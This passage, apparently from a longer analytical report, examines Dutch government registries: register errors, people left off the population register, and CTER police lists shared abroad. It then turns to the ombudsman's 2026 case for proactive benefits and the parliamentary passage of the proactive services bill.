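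Some of these errors are hard to avoid, because suspects do not have to help convict themselves and may give a false name, and fingerprints sometimes become available only later. These difficulties do not explain why, as Van Bruggen acknowledged, the criminal justice system still had no standing process for finding and correcting the errors.

He told people who had suffered harm that they could turn to, among others, the Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties, a reporting point for errors in government registries. It seems to be the closest to the correction point that Spanninga and colleagues proposed, but Van Bruggen did not mention any power to order a repair.

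### People missing from the population register

Being left out of a register can also harm people. Van Zutphen investigated this in the Nationale ombudsman's 2016 report *Een mens leeft, een systeem niet* ("A person lives, a system doesn't"). The title quotes a municipal official.

Someone without a home needs an income before a housing association will put them on its list. That income may have to come from social assistance, which the municipality pays only to people registered there. They need an address to register, and they need a home to have an address. Health insurance also depends on registration. One man said he could not renew his driving licence or identity card, get help with his debts or even go to the food bank.

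The law allows a person in this position to use a postal address in any municipality, where someone else receives their official mail. But a family of five, whose rented house had been sold, wrote that their municipality had struck them off the register and said it had no postal addresses to offer. The municipality sent them to the Salvation Army and to social work, and both sent them back.

Van Zutphen's office received 492 complaints about the population register between January 2015 and mid-September 2016, though only a few dozen a year were about registration itself. It also questioned 283 municipalities, of which 234 replied. He concluded that people who live in the Netherlands must always be able to register, whatever their housing situation. He wanted municipalities to help people at whichever counter they came to, train their staff and share solutions. He also wanted officials to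 be free to depart from the standard rules. On the day he published the report, the interior ministry issued new guidance on postal addresses that took his findings into account.

Municipalities have reason to be strict, because other agencies rely on the register to pay benefits and detect fraud, and a false address can do damage far outside the municipality. But removing people does not necessarily make the register more reliable. Officials can record someone they cannot place as "departed, destination unknown", which makes the register wrong if that person is still in the Netherlands. One official told the investigators that his municipality was inclined to do this to a man because it could find no other solution, although it did not feel right.

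A municipality can also check where people live by sending inspectors to their homes, but these visits can intrude too far. Van Zutphen's 2025 report *Oost West, Thuis Best?* ("East, west, home's best?", 2025/073) deals with a home visit by population-register inspectors.

### Police entries that travel abroad

Errors are hardest to correct in records that people are not allowed to see. Several people complained to Van Zutphen that foreign border guards had questioned them, turned them away or locked them up, and they did not know why. They suspected that Dutch police had registered them under counter-terrorism, extremism and radicalisation (CTER). The Nationale ombudsman's *Blind vertrouwen?* ("Blind trust?", 2024) describes how such an entry comes about.

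A police officer who notices something that might point to extremism, such as a flag with certain symbols, attaches a CTER code to the event. An intelligence unit assesses it and rejects about 60 per cent of these reports, but the rejected ones stay visible in the police system for five years. If the unit accepts the report, it puts the people involved in a thematic register. The register holds tens of thousands of names, most of them from foreign services. The police actively follow only a few hundred people, whom they discuss with the Public Prosecution Service. These people do not have to be suspects in a criminal case, and the prosecutors can approve an international alert for them.

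Before 2018 the police used a list of people who had travelled to jihadist conflict zones, might do so or helped others to go. About 400 people were on it at some point. The police shared the whole list with Germany, Belgium, Turkey, the United States and the EU police agency Europol, among others, and Turkey copied it into its own system. Today prosecutors assess each international alert individually. The police still send Belgium and Germany a twice-yearly list of the people they follow, and the United States gets a narrower selection of high-risk cases.

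One man could no longer visit his in-laws because several countries refused him entry. Another heard at a border that he was listed as "a dangerous person". DutchNews' *Ombudsman* (2024) describes an IT consultant who cleared his name and got an official letter saying he was not a suspect, but still could not enter the United States or Mexico. DutchNews reports that Van Zutphen believed hundreds of people were affected. In his own report, he is more cautious and calls the size of the group unclear. Most of the people he spoke to could not establish that a CTER entry had caused their problems.

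The complainants had tried to find out through the law on police data, which gives people a right to see and correct their records. The police can refuse for reasons such as national security. Some applicants got a printout with hardly any information, and others got no answer. The military police, which guard the borders, sent one man to the regular police, but it later turned out that the military police were the right agency to ask. Van Zutphen could inspect secret files himself but could not tell complainants what was in them, and he has no authority over the intelligence services.

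Privacy rules can also make wrong data harder to correct. The police must delete old data, so after a while they may be able to see that there was an alert but not why. Deletion protects people from old suspicions at home, but it can also destroy the evidence they need to challenge any record a foreign country has kept.

### What the minister and the police did

Van Zutphen accepted that the government must sometimes register people without telling them, so he wanted stronger safeguards: recorded reasons for every decision, structural independent oversight, and a way for people to have a decision reviewed even if they cannot see the file themselves. He recommended that the justice minister and the agencies fix the shortcomings in all these areas.

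The minister replied within a week in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024). He agreed with the report's general thrust and published a guide to requesting access and correction. He said he would ask the police and military police to explain how an alert could affect someone's life, and would explore whether oversight needed strengthening. A lawyer had already told Van Zutphen's investigators that a guide would not solve the problem, because the problem lay within the agencies, which gave people decisions they could neither use nor check.

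The agencies explained that after the attacks in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016, politicians expected the police not to miss a single signal. The police also keep the indicators in their risk model secret, because people with bad intentions could use them to avoid detection. That is a good reason to keep information from the people on a list, but an independent supervisor could still have full access.

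The police also investigated their own use of the lists, finishing in July 2025. The justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reviewed this investigation in *Terrorismelijsten en (internationale) informatiedeling door de politie* (December 2025 or later). The police had found no sign that anyone was wrongly on the old list. The inspectors found no support for this conclusion in the police's account, which rested mostly on documents from one person's mailbox. Those documents showed that the police had often shared the list every two weeks, that prosecutors had given blanket permission for many alerts, and that some countries had kept the data longer than agreed or used it for no-fly lists. The inspectors did not examine whether individual people belonged on the list, and it may no longer be possible to find out because the police have destroyed many of the records.

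The minister had also written that data shared abroad was beyond Dutch control. The Netherlands cannot make another country delete a record, but it can tell that country that the record is out of date. In one case, the police agreed to do this once, through diplomatic channels, after a man held them liable. They also agreed to add that he was not a suspect in a criminal investigation. A foreign government may still ignore such a message, but the message is more likely to get the record changed than a letter the traveller has to show at the border.

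## Sharing data to give people what they are entitled to

Van Zutphen wants public bodies to share more data when this helps people, despite the harm that shared data did in these cases. On 21 May 2026 he published a vision paper on proactive government with his annual report. A proactive government uses the data it already holds to tell people what they are entitled to, or awards it without waiting for an application. In the covering letter to the House, the Nationale ombudsman (2026) called this the norm.

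The Nationale ombudsman's *Ombudsvisie Proactieve overheid* treats a proactive approach by government as part of proper conduct. Government usually has a good idea of who qualifies for support, but often waits for them to apply. Van Zutphen argues that this excludes people because they cope badly with bureaucracy, whether or not they want the help. He had already asked for a proactive approach in investigations into poverty and debt and in a 2025 letter of concern about the energy fund.

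### How much goes unclaimed

Non-take-up means that people do not receive a benefit or service to which they are entitled. Van Zutphen cites several studies of it. The government's economic research bureau, CPB, put non-take-up at between 8 and 11.8 per cent for three allowances, which help with health insurance, rent and the cost of children. In 2021, more than a billion euros went unclaimed, roughly €1,000 for each missed allowance. The Labour Inspectorate and the budgeting institute Nibud found that non-take-up of other support for people on low incomes was much higher.

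| Support | Non-take-up |
|---|---|
| Care allowance | 679,000 people |
| Housing allowance | 196,000 households |
| Child budget | 99,000 households |
| General social assistance | 37 per cent |
| UWV supplements that bring an income up to the social minimum | 35 to 68 per cent |
| Municipal schemes for people on low incomes | 50 to 70 per cent on average |

A 2023 review of 114 studies, which Van Zutphen cites, found a similar pattern. Almost everyone who qualifies for a state pension or child benefit, neither of which depends on income, receives it. Take-up is lowest for top-ups for people who have little. Some people do not know about a scheme or misjudge whether they qualify, while others feel ashamed or want to avoid the bureaucracy. The number of schemes does not help either, as researchers counted 82 poverty schemes in 24 municipalities.

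Many people also fear having to pay money back, with good reason. Of the 8 million allowances the government awards each year, 2.3 million (29 per cent) turn out to be too high. Research at Leiden University found that people who had faced large repayments sometimes gave up on allowances even when they needed them.

### Four goals and three conditions

Van Zutphen sets four goals. Government should award support automatically as far as possible, especially where a scheme places no obligations on the recipient. It should keep paperwork to a minimum, so if a scheme has obligations, such as looking for work, government should offer people a pre-filled form. Once it has awarded support, it should not reclaim the money ("awarded is awarded"). People should be able to see which data government uses, how it links that data and what it calculates from it, and to find out what else they could get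 and on what terms.

Awarding benefits automatically would do less for social assistance, where non-take-up is far higher than for the three allowances. Social assistance comes with obligations, so most people who miss out on it would still have to apply, though with an easier form.

"Awarded is awarded" is probably the most expensive goal, and Van Zutphen does not estimate its cost. If the government stopped reclaiming money but kept calculating allowances as it does now, it would have to absorb 2.3 million excessive awards a year. It could instead use income figures that the tax authority has already settled, but then someone whose income had just fallen would temporarily get too little. Van Zutphen cites Belgium as evidence that certainty is possible, but his example is the city of Ghent, whose services are much smaller than a national system of allowances. He also does not say whether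 the promise covers people who gave false information, though any workable rule would presumably exclude them.

He attaches three conditions to the goals:

- The data must be current and of good quality, and government must repair errors quickly at every agency.
- Agencies need a clear legal basis for getting the data, and may use them only to help people, not for enforcement.
- People must be able to opt out, understand what they give up by doing so, and change their minds later.

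The first condition is far from being met. The woman fined for cars that were not hers had her fines cancelled several times before anyone corrected the error that caused them. On the third condition, one of Van Zutphen's own good examples is stricter than an opt-out. Since 2024, parents of children who need intensive care have automatically received double child benefit if the child qualifies for long-term care, but only after they agree to the data sharing.

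### The letter and the pre-ticked box

The paper's best evidence comes from two attempts to raise take-up. In one, the benefits office and the health ministry sent personal letters to over 200,000 people who might be entitled to care allowance for the previous year. More than 72,000 of them, just over 35 per cent, applied. Van Zutphen calls the letter effective, and it probably is, given how little a letter costs. But he mentions no comparison group, so some recipients might have applied anyway, and the figure counts applications rather than awards.

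The other attempt came from the student finance agency DUO. Students whose parents have a low income can get a supplementary grant, but they used to have to ask for it. DUO now ticks the box for this grant by default on its student finance application form, then checks whether the student qualifies. It also told students who had not applied that they could still do so retroactively. The application rate rose from 73 to 93 per cent in vocational education and from 69 to 90 per cent in higher education, presumably among students who qualified.

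This is a before-and-after comparison of two changes made together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. But the share of students who did not apply fell by at least two-thirds, and such a large drop is hard to explain any other way. The form probably did better than the letter because students were already filling it in and only had to leave a box ticked, while the letter's recipients had to start an application. A form like this therefore cannot reach people who never apply for anything. Pre-ticked boxes can also do harm, as they did in MijnOverheid.

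Some of the paper's examples rely on personal contact. When someone has not paid their health insurance premium for six months, the agency CAK takes over the collection at a higher rate. In a pilot, UWV, CAK and municipalities used data to find people on a disability benefit who had fallen far behind on their premiums, and UWV offered them a personal conversation. Its staff worked out what each person needed, and could direct them to debt counselling or point out that they had never claimed care allowance. In the first phase, in Rotterdam, CAK could stop collecting in 43 per cent of cases.

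### What automatic award would change

About 130,000 people who got the care allowance letter did not apply. Some will not have qualified, since the letter said only that they might. Others may have feared having to repay the money, or never opened the letter. Awarding the allowance automatically would have reached everyone in this group whose records correctly showed they were entitled to it.

Automatic payment would also have carried over any errors in the records. Someone who knows they earn more than the records show can ignore a letter, but an automatic payment arrives before they can check the records. If the benefits office later asks for the money back, they are in debt for money they never requested. Automatic award is therefore only safe for citizens if "awarded is awarded" also applies, so that the state pays for its own mistakes.

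Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. If a record overstates someone's income, the system pays nothing, and the person may never learn that their entitlement was checked, whereas a rejected applicant has a decision to contest. The stop button from the 2021 vision paper would help little here, because the person does not know there is anything to stop. Van Zutphen's goal of giving people insight into their data would help those who look. For everyone else, agencies would need to keep accepting ordinary applications and preferably tell people when a check finds no entitlement.

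Van Zutphen notes that a higher benefit, even when correctly awarded, can leave someone worse off overall by ending their right to an allowance or municipal support. He describes this as a fault of the present system, but automatic awards would not fix it unless the agency looked at all of a person's support together.

### A bill that lets agencies offer help

Bill 36799, from the Ministry of Social Affairs, would put part of this into law. It would let UWV, SVB and municipalities contact people who may be entitled to income support, according to a paper from the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, 2025). A government leaflet, *De overheid gaat je uit zichzelf wijzen of je recht hebt*, gives the example of someone who applies for one benefit and immediately sees whether they qualify for others.

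The bill covers finding people, informing and advising them, and helping them apply. It would therefore work more like the care allowance letter than an automatic award. The finance ministry has announced a separate law for the allowances.

Van Zutphen welcomed the bill but objected that it covered only UWV, SVB and municipalities, leaving out the tax authority and DUO, which hold relevant income data. He also objected that it made proactive help optional, so someone's chance of hearing about support could depend on where they lived. Early in 2026 the government changed the bill (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Each body may still decide whether to offer proactive help, but if it does, it must use the available data it needs.

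Don Ceder, an MP for the ChristenUnie, wanted to go further. In the committee debate of 7 September, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026), he proposed that agencies offer proactive help by default and explain why if they do not. Ceulemans, of the right-wing party JA21, thought this came close to publicly shaming municipalities. In his view, whether a municipality spends money and staff on approaching people is a political choice. That is a fair point about schemes a municipality has set up itself, but it is weaker for social assistance, because national law gives people that right wherever they live.

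### Data protection as a reason not to help

Van Zutphen writes that agencies still use the GDPR too often as a reason not to do the right thing for a citizen. He argues that data protection is not an absolute right and that government has to weigh it against other fundamental rights. The constitution also makes government responsible for people's basic security of income. He gives no example of an agency using privacy law as a reason not to help, but the interior ministry's early reluctance, on privacy grounds, to write to MijnOverheid users at home is similar.

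The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reviewed a draft of the bill in its *Wetgevingstoets concept voor de Wet proactieve dienstverlening SZW* (2024), two years before his paper. Its main objection was that the draft relied on existing articles that require everyone to supply all data an agency needs for its tasks. Such wording hardly limits anything, and people cannot foresee what will happen to their data. The authority did not object to proactive help as such, but it wanted the law or a decree to name the categories of data, or the government to explain why this was impossible or undesirable. It warned that the provisions might otherwise conflict with higher law and have to be left unapplied.

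It said that simpler schemes and forms could also reduce non-take-up, and that the government had not explained well enough what it was doing to simplify them. It also said the law should require the three kinds of agency to keep a joint register of people who opt out, and should state who is responsible for it. Agencies should delete the data once they have given the help, it said, unless they need them for another legal task.

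Van Zutphen agrees with much of this, and he too wants simpler schemes and a solid legal basis for sharing. He and the authority differ more on how specific that basis should be. He cites with approval a state commission's proposal for one general provision that would let agencies work together proactively in citizens' interests, and points to France, which has such a provision for data sharing. With a general provision, agencies would not have to wait for a new law for every exchange. But it could easily bring back the open-ended wording that the authority criticised, unless lower-level rules specified the data. Van Zutphen is also open to the alternative, a set of specific laws that fit together. The authority has not simply opposed such laws. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) drew attention to several bills in preparation on known data-sharing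 bottlenecks, including this one, and suggested that ministries discuss especially intrusive plans with it early.

The government met some of the criticism. The bill as introduced, published by the Eerste Kamer (the Senate), lets agencies keep data supplied by others for no more than twelve months. It also lets them exchange data to find out whether it is useful for proactive help, but only if a decree names that data. According to 1848.nl's *Reactie op verzoek commissie over toezenden conceptbesluit proactieve dienstverlening SZW* (2026), the minister sent the House a draft of the decree on 31 August 2026 and warned that parts of it could still change.

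### Data for helping and data for checking

The bill also bars agencies from using data supplied for proactive help to carry out enforcement, which is what Van Zutphen wants. Edgar Mulder, of the radical-right PVV, tried to remove this ban by amendment. In *Gewijzigd amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder* (2026), he argued that the law should not force government to ignore concrete signs of abuse, although he added that not every mistake is fraud. The minister advised the House to vote against the amendment because helping people and checking them are different purposes, according to 1848.nl's *Appreciatie amendement van het lid Edgar Mulder ter vervanging van nr. 37* (2026).

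Mulder's argument is partly persuasive, since many people would find it odd if an official saw evidence of abuse and had to ignore it. But people who avoid support because they fear repayments are unlikely to welcome an offer of help that could start an investigation. The ban also hinders enforcement fairly little, because the tax authority and the benefit agencies can already share data to check whether payments are lawful, as Ceder points out in a note to an amendment on tax data (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The law therefore allowed them to share data to check people before it allowed them to share it to help.

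This also limits what the ban can protect. An agency that may not use a fact supplied for proactive help may be able to request the same fact through the older route. The ban also doesn't cover data the agency already had in its own files. People's fears about this have a history, because SyRI also combined data from different agencies. Both the bill and the draft decree, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Besluit proactieve dienstverlening SZW*, remove SyRI's legal basis.

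Ceder wanted to bring the tax authority into the scheme because eligibility depends largely on income and assets. Ceder (2026), in *Amendement van het lid Ceder*, proposed that the authority give municipalities all the data they need for proactive help. In the debate, Schenk, of the far-right Forum voor Democratie, worried that details of people's savings would end up in many more places. Hackers had recently taken 500,000 documents from the municipality of Epe. Ceder replied that the tax authority could send a tick for each person who might qualify, without sharing the tax return. Schenk (2026), in *Motie van het lid Schenk*, asked the government to ensure that municipalities receive only such a signal.

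A tick exposes much less than a tax return, but it is harder to explain. A municipal official who sees only a yes or a no cannot tell a resident which figure produced it or whether that figure is right. This would fall short of the 2021 standard, which requires the official on the phone to be able to explain a decision. The tax authority itself would have to explain the tick and correct any error, without sending the resident back and forth.

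### The vote and the money

The House passed the bill on 29 September 2026. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kamer stemt in met Wet proactieve dienstverlening* that municipalities may exchange data with the tax authority, among others. This partly meets Van Zutphen's first objection. Van Zutphen's second objection, that municipalities can choose not to take part, seems to stand, because Enneking describes the law as giving them more opportunities. After the House, a bill goes to the Senate, which can reject it but not amend it.

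Money may matter as much as the law. Ceder said in the debate that the cabinet had first cut the bill's funding and then found the money again in the child budget, one of the three allowances that many people already miss out on. According to 1848.nl's *Dekking proactieve dienstverlening (algemene bijstand)* (2026), the minister told the House four days before the vote that he had also found one-off funding for proactive help with general social assistance in 2027, which leaves later years open. Van Zutphen considers it improper for government to budget based on current take-up when it knows that many people do not claim. His point is awkward for any finance minister because spending on benefits goes up if proactive help works.

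### More transparent citizens

In 2021 Van Zutphen's investigators warned that government could see more and more about citizens, while citizens were finding it harder to follow what government did. The 2026 paper does not cite the earlier one, and its proposals would let government see even more, because agencies would look through the data of people who had never asked them for anything.

The two papers are compatible if people get the insight into their data that the second one promises. But when the Court of Audit checked in 2019, people could not see online who had used their registry data. If agencies start sharing more before this changes, the imbalance will get worse, at least for a time. Van Zutphen says that sharing and safeguards must go together, but he does not say that sharing has to wait.

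The 2026 paper also omits parts of the 2021 standard. The standard required agencies to involve citizens in developing algorithms, whereas the paper calls for lawyers, policymakers and technicians to work together and gives citizens no role in the design. The paper does not mention the stop button either. The opt-out cannot replace it, because someone with a wrong record usually wants the right amount of support and would get none by opting out. The paper does say that people who suspect an error should get help easily, which would serve the same purpose if the person helping them had the authority to correct the error.

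The stronger reason for the change of emphasis is that the risks differ. The 2021 paper followed the childcare benefits scandal, while the 2026 paper is about people who miss out on money they are entitled to. A mistaken offer of help usually does much less damage than a mistaken accusation, so it makes sense to allow more automation for offers. This only holds if the data is kept away from enforcement, and Mulder's amendment would have needed only a few changed words to lift the ban.
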